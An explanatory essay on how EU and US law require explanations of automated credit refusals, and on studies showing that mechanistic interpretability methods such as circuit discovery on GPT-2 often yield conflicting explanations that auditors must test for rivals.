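EU and US law both give Alice a right to learn something about why the bank refused her loan. Neither requires the explanation to be the only one that fits the evidence, but some duties come close because they require the true cause of the decision. Other duties require a reason the applicant can act on, a description of the system's general logic, or enough information for a person to supervise the system. A bank may be able to meet these other duties with any valid explanation, even if a second analyst would have given a different one.

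### The GDPR and the phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has consented to it. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception has to let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

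The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the refusal was based on a different calculation.

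That court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court added that, for a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

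This last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment doesn't specify which changes to report, how many, or who chooses them. In the earlier example of the woman with a temporary contract, the bank could choose a counterfactual that hid the role of gender. The requirement to explain which data the system used is stricter. If gender affected the result, the bank would have to disclose that, whichever counterfactual it chose. It would also have to choose its attribution method carefully, because conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs that the model ignores.

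The explanation also has to be true, so if the agency's real calculation differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain the real one. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must let CK determine that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data, but it did not set out any way for her to test the explanation itself.

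An authority or a court can obtain more information than the applicant can. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work. An official is therefore much more likely than the applicant to discover that a second explanation fits equally well.

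Article 22 imposes a further duty that depends on a decision's true cause. With limited exceptions, the automated decisions it permits must not be based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. If one explanation of a refusal includes ethnicity and an equally good one leaves it out, an authority can't yet tell whether the bank broke the rule.

### The AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists assessing people's credit as a high-risk use. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

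In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could comply by documenting a SHAP tool and its known faults. The article does not require a particular explanation method or a check that two methods agree.

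Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. Interpreting the output correctly doesn't presuppose one true explanation. A reviewer who sees that Alice has a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk can interpret the number correctly without knowing how the model arrived at it. She might also need the reasons before deciding whether to override the refusal, but Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

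Providers also have to write technical documentation. Point 2 of Annex IV requires it to describe the "general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Developers can report much of this directly because it concerns decisions they made. The relevance of the parameters is harder to establish. If "parameters" means inputs, their relevance can depend on the importance measure and the comparison group. If it means the learned weights of a neural network, there may be billions of them, and few mean anything on their own.

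Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, covering the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions an employee makes based on a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a human made the final decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects its practical effect to be limited, because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

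In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. The amending regulation, which the Council of the European Union (2026) published with Parliament, applies Articles 13 and 14 and the Annex IV documentation to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

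The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date remained 2 August 2026, so the right already exists formally. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, and the amended Act doesn't resolve whether applicants can use the right before then. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until that date, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

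A transitional rule may be an even bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date, the Act applies to providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this rule would also exempt a private bank's existing credit model from Article 86 unless the bank significantly changes its design. If the decision to refuse Alice was fully automated, the GDPR gives her a much firmer right to an explanation.

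### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and telling an applicant that her score was too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may list "length of employment" without telling her how much longer she would have to work.

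Regulation B therefore comes closer than the other provisions to requiring a true cause, but it doesn't require one particular method for choosing the principal reasons. Under the commentary, a creditor may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, compare the applicant with all applicants, or use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

These comparisons can produce different letters. Under the bank's formula, 0.5 × income + 1 × years employed, the applicant who scored 17 lost the most points on income when compared with all past applicants. Suppose people who narrowly reach the pass mark of 20 earn 32 and have worked for five years, on average. Compared with them, the same applicant loses 1 point on income and 3 on employment. The principal reason is income in the first letter and employment in the second, and either letter could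 comply. The bank could list both reasons here. But the commentary advises against giving more than about four, and with a hundred inputs, different comparisons can still produce different lists of four.

Regulation B thus allows explanations to differ because of how a bank defines the comparison, but differences caused by noise in the computation are much harder to defend. At most one of Alice's two SHAP lists can match the exact calculation, so a bank that simply reported its first run could easily have left out a principal reason.

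US regulators now offer lenders less guidance on explaining their decisions than they did a few years ago. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it didn't describe the real one. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

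The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. The CFPB (2025) called the decision "not necessarily final" in its notice, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the CFPB didn't criticise any specific interpretation there (NCLC, 2025). A lender still owes Alice accurate reasons, but it no longer has current CFPB guidance on what that means when a model is too complex to read.

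The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), lists three main changes. None concerns the reasons for a refusal, but one may make explanations more important. The CFPB removed all references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral rule can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than another. If courts accept this change, which is uncertain, people who allege discrimination will have to rely less on unequal approval rates and more on evidence of what the model used.

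Banks largely decide for themselves how to check their models internally. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It recommends critical review by independent experts, and mentions "interpretability measures" as one option when it isn't practical to evaluate a model's theory. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes refusal letters.

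### One refusal under each duty

Suppose the bank buys its score from a vendor and doesn't know the formula. It sends the vendor each applicant's income, years of employment and age. Every past applicant started work at 22, so years employed always equals age minus 22. Two formulas then fit every score on file:

0.5 × income + years employed

0.5 × income + (age − 22)

The refused applicant is 24, earns €30,000 and has worked for two years. Both formulas give 15 + 2 = 17. The formulas are incompatible explanations, and the difference matters legally because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts the use of age.

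The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that an income of €36,000 would have led to approval, since 18 + 2 = 20 under either formula. But it can't say whether the system used age or employment, so it can't write a reliable American refusal letter. The applicant's largest loss compared with people who narrowly pass is 3 points, and the bank would have to attribute it to either "length of employment" or "age". Listing both wouldn't help, because the system scored only one of them.

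A reviewer who has to oversee the system is in a better position, because she can investigate or set the refusal aside if the bank tells her that the score might depend on age. A report that mentioned only employment would look clearer but give her less reason to intervene. The duty to understand a system's limitations arguably includes knowing when an explanation is uncertain in this way.

The table assumes that nobody has yet worked out which formula is right.

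| Duty | What it needs | Status in December 2026 | Can the bank or vendor comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15: what would have changed the result | a reason to act on | in force | yes |
| GDPR, Article 15: which data the system used | a true cause | in force | no |
| Regulation B: principal reasons | a true cause | in force | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | in force on paper, scope disputed | yes for the role, doubtful for the main elements |
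| AI Act, Annex IV | general logic | from December 2027 | in part |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | enough for oversight | from December 2027 | yes, if the reviewer knows about the doubt |
| US model-risk guidance | enough for oversight | voluntary | yes, if the bank's experts know about the doubt |

The bank could find out which formula the model uses by submitting one artificial application, from a 24-year-old with an income of €30,000 and five years of employment. The first formula gives 20 and an approval, and the second gives 17 and a refusal. The revised US guidance recognises that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks develop an understanding of the models they buy. In this case, a bank that sent the letter without running the query would be solely at fault.

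### Inner workings or usable information

Some readers of these laws think an explanation must reveal how a system works internally. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as a duty to provide detailed information on data and formulas. The best argument for this reading came from the Austrian court, which feared that the right would be useless if companies could give false information that no one could check. Bordt and colleagues' case against relying on post-hoc explanations in disputes also supports it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, though it doesn't call for formulas. An effective challenge is difficult if the bank can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

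Others think that people need only information they can use. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals, which they argued could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone examining the model's inner workings. Another law firm, CMS, summed up the judgment as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). This is closer to the Court's decision, which expressly held that providing a complex formula would not be enough.

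The judgment suggests a compromise in which the applicant receives a short explanation and an authority or court can examine the details behind it. This addresses much of the Austrian court's concern, but only if someone examines those details. The bank can still choose which true counterfactual to present.

Even the stricter reading rarely requires anyone to identify a circuit. The duties to individuals concern personal data, factors and reasons, which often stay the same whichever circuit an analyst finds. Annex IV is the most likely exception, because it covers the general logic of "the algorithms". A provider can describe the training method, the inputs and the objective without claiming to know which algorithm the network learned. Some researchers have also turned circuits into statements for the Annex IV file, but an analyst who later finds a different circuit could then contradict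 the provider.

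## Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

If a provider bases part of its Annex IV file on a circuit, a second analyst who repeats the work with other reasonable settings may find a different circuit and contradict the file. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how often this would happen for one language model. Mahale, an independent researcher, also develops Glassbox, an open-source toolkit that already searches models for circuits and drafts Annex IV documentation.

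The experiment used GPT-2 small and the familiar task of supplying the right name in a sentence about two people. An analyst looking for a circuit has to make seven choices, including how to score connections and what to substitute for the components left out. Mahale took every option from published code, so that a competent analyst could defend it, and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The options gave 15,840 complete sets of choices, called specifications.

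A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the file. The main version names the part of the model that dominates the circuit, such as the early or the late layers, and gives the circuit's size class. The program doesn't use a language model, so the same circuit always gives the same statement. Of the specifications, 7,561 produced a statement.

### Flip rate and modal share

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N specifications produce statements and n_c of them produce statement c, the flip rate is

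F = 1 − Σ_c n_c (n_c − 1) / ( N (N − 1) ).

The modal share is the share of specifications behind the commonest statement, or the largest n_c divided by N.

Suppose ten analysts file statements about the same system. Six file one statement, three file another, and one files a third. The two analysts disagree in 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 27 of the 45 possible pairs, so the flip rate is 27/45 = 0.6. The modal share is 6/10, which is also 0.6.

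Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. The loosest tolerance in the plan was 0.2, which requires a modal share of 0.8, so the ten analysts' most common statement fails. The criterion is not especially strict, because a statement shared by eight of the ten analysts would pass even though at least 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) would disagree.

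### Results for GPT-2

The flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. One of the two most common statements placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the other placed it in the late layers. An authority that commissioned two analyses could therefore easily have received contradictory accounts of where the behaviour happens.

Mahale also tried simpler statements and more detailed ones, some for people who supervise the system and some for people affected by it. None reached a modal share of 80%. The highest, 72.9%, came from a rule that allowed only two possible statements.

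Agreeing on one of the seven choices helped less than one might hope:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| metric for judging a circuit | 59.4% |
| what replaces the excluded components | 70.1% |
| how the search scores connections | 70.2% |
| threshold for accepting a circuit | 70.7% |
| how to corrupt the sentences | 70.9% |
| wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
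| random seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the random seed removed almost none of the disagreement (last row), which suggests that computing noise has little to do with it. Most of the disagreement comes from choices analysts are free to make when defining the explanation. Some may also reflect true underdetermination, but the experiment can't separate the two, because analysts with different settings are often asking slightly different questions.

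A regulator could easily standardise the wrong choice. The combination of ablation method and sentence corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size and the metric for only 0.7%, but the metric had the most influence on the statement an analyst would file.

Circuit size, which results from the analyst's choices, also matters a great deal. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The flip rate was 57.3% when the statement left out size and named only the dominant layers, and it fell to 27.1% when Mahale also compared only circuits of the same size.

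That last figure is an average over very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections yielded the same statement as others of their size, probably because such large circuits include most of the model's components. Without them, Mahale's counts imply that about 45% of same-size pairs differed.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When circuits of equal size were compared, the flip rate was 27.5% for those the search found and 42.3% for random ones. The random circuits' overall flip rate of 67.7% made them look more consistent, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components and so can produce only one statement. The search therefore finds something real, even though its results vary too much to file.

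### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one task and one small model from 2019. Larger models have more components and layers, and Mahale says it isn't obvious whether their flip rates would be higher or lower. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, with a smaller grid and criteria for what would count as a replication. This test had not yet been run as of the August paper. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found similar ones for the names task. That is reassuring about using one method on several models, but it doesn't show whether different methods would agree on the same model, which the replication has to test.

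More than half of the specifications, 52.3%, produced no statement. One of the seven search objectives in the software library didn't run on the library's own standard task. Some metrics also had more failures than others, so some of the apparent influence of the metric may come from which specifications produced a statement. If we count the failures, the most common statement came from just under 20% of the planned specifications. But an analyst whose search failed would probably change the settings and try again, so 41.1%, which excludes the failures, is the fairer figure.

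A more serious problem is that a third of the surviving circuits had only ten connections. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns against treating differences between circuits as evidence about mechanism when the circuits don't explain their own data. By that standard, much of the 73.2% is disagreement between circuits that no analyst should file. But removing the smallest circuits wouldn't eliminate the disagreement, because 51% of pairs still disagreed among circuits with 1,000 connections, and 57% did among those with 2,000.

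The rule for writing the statements gives a circuit's location and size, but Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic. "The behaviour is in the late layers" explains little of that logic. A rule that described the computation, such as copying the name that appears only once, might also produce more agreement. But complete agreement is easy to get with a statement so vague that every circuit supports it, such as "the model uses attention heads", so a high modal share is informative only if the statement rules out some circuits.

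Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible methods, including a newer kind of ablation, but adding methods could also lower the rate. If ten more analysts joined the original ten and all filed the most common statement, the split would be 16, 3 and 1, and the flip rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. The calculation also gives every specification equal weight. If most analysts kept the default settings, two real filings would conflict less often than two random specifications do.

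### Different mistakes, perhaps the same job

Two of Mahale's circuits typically shared only 4% of their connections. They also seemed to behave differently. Mahale recorded which sentences each circuit got right, and found that two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average, hardly more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.015. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

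so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism in different words. This seems to contradict Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different connections mostly do the same job.

But two circuits can do the same task with high accuracy and still have a kappa near zero. Suppose each gets 95 of 100 sentences right, and they fail on different sentences. They agree on 90 sentences, a rate of 0.90. By chance, we would expect a rate of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Two circuits that only guess also have a kappa near zero. We can therefore infer from a low kappa that the circuits don't share their mistakes, but not that they get their right answers in different ways.

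The experiments also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the task. Mahale changed the search settings, which can change what a circuit has to do, and kept many circuits that hardly work. Both findings could easily be right. Applying the transfer tests from Makou and colleagues to Mahale's best circuits could show whether the accurate circuits from different settings share a computation.

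It might not matter to the provider whether the two analysts' circuits do the same job. Circuits that do can still lie in different layers, and the analysts would then file contradictory statements about where the job is done. Mahale's evidence for this is mixed. Statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs, while circuits disagreed on 39.7% of sentences, but this gap fell below Mahale's threshold or reversed at six of the ten circuit sizes.

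### Why one circuit gets many scores

Researchers knew by 2024 that a circuit's score depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then tested the best-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2 again. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name:

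recovered share = (circuit's preference for the right name) / (full model's preference) × 100%.

Miller and colleagues varied whether they disabled whole components or single connections, what values they substituted, and whether they treated each word position separately. Depending on these choices, the same circuit scored above 100%, meaning it preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong one. The version closest to the discoverers' description of the circuit had a median score well above 100%.

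A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above in both. If we average the point differences first, the circuit recovers 2/2.5 = 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Some individual sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but badly on many sentences.

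Some of these differences reflect a real choice about what the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers compiled from known programs instead of trained. One transformer computes what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Positions are the same in every input, so this connection belongs in the circuit if the analyst ablates with zeros but not with values from another input, like the constant components that Niels and Iván describe. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit for the right kind of ablation.

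In the names task, an analyst who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should set components to zero. An analyst who takes that decision for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name should set them to their average values. If the two don't state which question they are asking, they may seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

Later work has mostly responded by reporting more than one number. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and publishing how much the circuits vary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, provides several checks because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same attention heads by removing them and by patching in two directions, then reports how much the effect depends on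 the method. But the problem remains. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares a fixed list of circuits and finds that changing the intervention alone affects how often choosing by faithfulness score leads to a worse circuit, and how much worse that circuit is.

### Two explanations of one kind of network

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need shared guidelines for reviewing this kind of work. Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of network.

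The networks had learned to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. Given two of the 120 permutations of five objects, the network outputs the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in succession. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and selects the permutation that fits the product. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that each neuron deals with a set of permutations, such as the 24 that move the first object to second place. If the answer isn't in the set, the neuron makes the network favour the permutations outside it.

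Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons but not explained how the neurons work together. In their explanation, which accounts for both sets of observations, the neurons correspond to a small set of points in space, like the corners of a solid, and each permutation moves these points onto one another.

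Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to use it to prove that a network is accurate without running it on every input, since a good explanation should allow shortcuts. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked somewhat differently. The explanation from Stander and colleagues gave no useful guarantee for any network. The test is best at confirming explanations. A failed proof is only weak evidence against one, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have been too cautious.

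Ordinary interventions had not shown whether the explanation was right. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and got results consistent with their explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it.

Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in experimental method. Wu and colleagues' account suggests instead that both explanations were incomplete but compatible. Better reviewing alone would probably not have produced the combined explanation, which took new research. But one of the guidelines Lan and colleagues suggest, repeating a test on a baseline where it should fail, would have shown that the interventions were weak evidence.

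### Reviewing and filing by shared rules

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit in which a shared rule does change the verdict. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers patch its components and claim to have found the ones responsible. The auditors check the data and the code, repeat part of the experiment, and get similar results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

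For example, suppose a model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a raw score of 2 each and some irrelevant word a score of 3. When the model turns these scores into probabilities, "urgent" gets 21%. If a patch lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 47%, although its score still equals that of "non-urgent". The second analyst can give the auditors a good reason to prefer the metric that compares the two labels, because the study was presented as an explanation of the choice between them.

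Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticism, and where recurring lessons become guidelines. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by saying that early drafts would at least reveal where experts disagree. They also think general methods such as patching are likely to last, despite the concern that techniques change too fast. They haven't yet tested the platform. Mahale's results suggest that guidelines would have to cover most of the analyst's choices, because using a common metric alone left a flip rate of 59.4%. Fixing all seven choices would produce almost complete agreement, but the value of that agreement would depend on how good the reasons for the choices were.

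Mahale's filing procedure does not require anyone to decide which choices are right. A provider lists the defensible options with a source for each, publishes the rule that turns circuits into statements, and calculates the modal share and flip rate. The provider may file the statement if the modal share is high enough, but must report how many specifications failed. A regulator could check all this without being an expert in circuits.

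The weakness is that the provider writes the list of options. It could try many settings in private and declare only those that agree, like the bank that reruns a counterfactual search and keeps the results it likes. It would be safer for the regulator or an industry body to write the list. Even then, a high modal share would not prove the statement true, since every method on the list could share the same flaw. A harder version of the problem is whether a provider can credibly show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes this as "largely unsolved" even for models that anyone can download.

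The procedure doesn't depend on circuits, so a bank could apply it to a refusal letter. The applicant who scored 17 lost points on both income and employment, but lost more on income when compared with all past applicants and more on employment when compared with people who narrowly passed. If these comparisons are the only two specifications, "income was the main reason" has a modal share of 0.5 and fails. "Low income and a short employment history both lowered the score" gives the applicant less information, but it has a modal share of 1 because an analyst using either comparison would file it.

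## Tests for rival explanations

Analysts can agree on an explanation and still miss a rival, because their methods may share a flaw. An auditor who wants to know whether an explanation on file has a rival therefore has to look for one. There are five main ways of doing so:

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it produces | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the method with new random seeds | the explanation software | how often each answer appears | computing noise | rivals that the software rarely or never returns |
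| Vary the defensible choices | a list of choices, fixed beforehand | the choices that change the answer | free choices in the definition | a flaw common to every option on the list |
| Search for a rival on purpose | a score, and a margin for "equally good" | rivals, or none found | underdetermination | rivals that the search can't reach or the score undervalues |
| Find a case on which rivals disagree | at least two rivals, and new inputs or interventions | a shorter list of rivals | whether new evidence can settle the matter | rivals that nobody has listed |
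| Run controls | random networks, random circuits, values from other inputs | the score of a worthless explanation | evidence too weak to exclude anything | rivals that all beat the control |

### Repeating the method and changing its settings

Suppose a search program returns a rival explanation on 10% of its runs. The chance that five runs all miss it is 59% (0.9⁵ = 0.59). The auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. A rival that appears on 1% of runs requires 299. Five identical answers are weak evidence even against a common rival, since one that appears on 45% of runs would still be missed by all five about 5% of the time. But reruns often take little time. At the ten seconds per explanation that Hwang and colleagues needed for SHAP, 29 runs take about five minutes.

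If the answers vary, the auditor should repeat the test with more computation. Taking four times as many samples roughly halves the noise in a SHAP value, so lists that differ only because of noise will become more alike, but differences between equally good circuits will remain.

Rerunning the search with the same settings can't reveal a rival explanation that appears only when components are tested in a different order, so the auditor should vary the settings too. The flip rate from the previous section measures how often such changes alter the filed statement. Varying several settings together, as well as one at a time, is worthwhile because two of them may matter only in combination. When a change in settings alters the answer, the auditor should check whether the settings correspond to different questions, as two comparison groups do in SHAP. If they do, there is no point in trying to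 decide which answer is right.

### Searching for a rival on purpose

The most direct way to look for a rival explanation is to forbid the one already on file. For a circuit, the auditor removes its components from the candidates and searches the rest, or penalises the search for reusing them. For a counterfactual, the auditor holds fixed the features it changed. If the bank told an applicant to earn more, the auditor can keep income the same and look for another change that would win approval. When explanations are small, the auditor can try every subset, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does for 19 small circuits. One of those circuits had 12 connections, although 3 were enough.

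A search for rival explanations depends on the score used to judge whether a rival is equally good. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the usual faithfulness score was higher for the worse of two equally large circuits in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which program had found the circuits. The worse circuit was the one that gave the same answer as the full model on fewer prompts in a new set.

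Much of the problem comes from the values that replace the excluded parts. For the task of predicting a later year, the paper also compares circuits made by editing a published one. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs that the researchers had selected for this test. The measure of which circuit was better also used values from other prompts, which favors that kind of replacement in the comparison. Still, a rival that scores slightly below the filed explanation may be better, so an auditor should set a generous margin and keep every rival that scores within it.

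### Making the rivals disagree

When two explanations have passed the same tests, more tests of that kind won't separate them. The auditor should work out what each explanation predicts for many possible inputs and interventions, then run a test where the predictions differ. The artificial application from the 24-year-old with five years of employment was such a test, because the employment formula predicted an approval and the age formula predicted a refusal.

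An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the list of rival explanations. Singling out one of the 85 perfect circuits in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network would therefore take at least seven such experiments in the worst case, since six can distinguish at most 64 circuits. It would take more if the available experiments split the list unevenly, and it would be impossible if two circuits gave the same result in every experiment.

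Asking fewer questions doesn't help an auditor choose between explanations that tie with perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that an explanation with a perfect score on a list of questions also has a perfect score on any part of that list, so removing questions can add ties but never break one. The paper recommends narrowing the set of admissible explanations when the evidence covers only inputs and outputs or when the set is very flexible. It recommends intervening in more ways when the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behavior.

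A report must claim only what its test supports. For example, Joshi and colleagues point out that an internal state can predict when a language model will decline a harmful request without causing the refusal.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. The claims are that the circuit does the task as well as the model, that nothing outside the circuit does the task, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

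The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The hypothesis is

| P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < ε.

Shi and colleagues used a tolerance of ε = 0.1, which allows the circuit to beat the model between 40% and 60% of the time. The test counts wins but ignores their size, so a circuit that was slightly better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

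For the independence test, the analyst removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. If the circuit fully accounts for the model's behavior, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The analyst measures how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffles one set many times to see how much dependence chance alone would produce.

The minimality test looks for useless connections. Removing a connection e from a circuit C changes its score s by

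δ(e, C) = E | s(C) − s(C without e) |

on average. To judge whether this is large, the analyst adds random paths to the circuit, assumes they are useless, and measures the effect of removing connections from them. A connection in the original circuit counts as necessary if removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of these dummies. Because the analyst tests many connections, each one has to meet a stricter standard of evidence before the analyst calls it unnecessary.

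Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| two circuits built into compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| supplying the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| predicting a later year | fail | fail | fail |

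The last two circuits come from GPT-2, and the two above them come from much smaller models. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

The independence test is the most useful of the three for finding rivals, because it can detect a second mechanism outside the circuit. In the credit system, where either A or B is enough to refuse an applicant, the circuit "A alone" fails this test. With A removed, B still refuses the same applicants, so the remaining system's scores follow the full system's, as long as scores vary between applicants. But the true circuit, which contains both A and B, fails the minimality test, because removing either one changes nothing. No circuit in that system can pass all three tests. An auditor who sees this pattern should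 suspect redundancy before concluding that the search went wrong.

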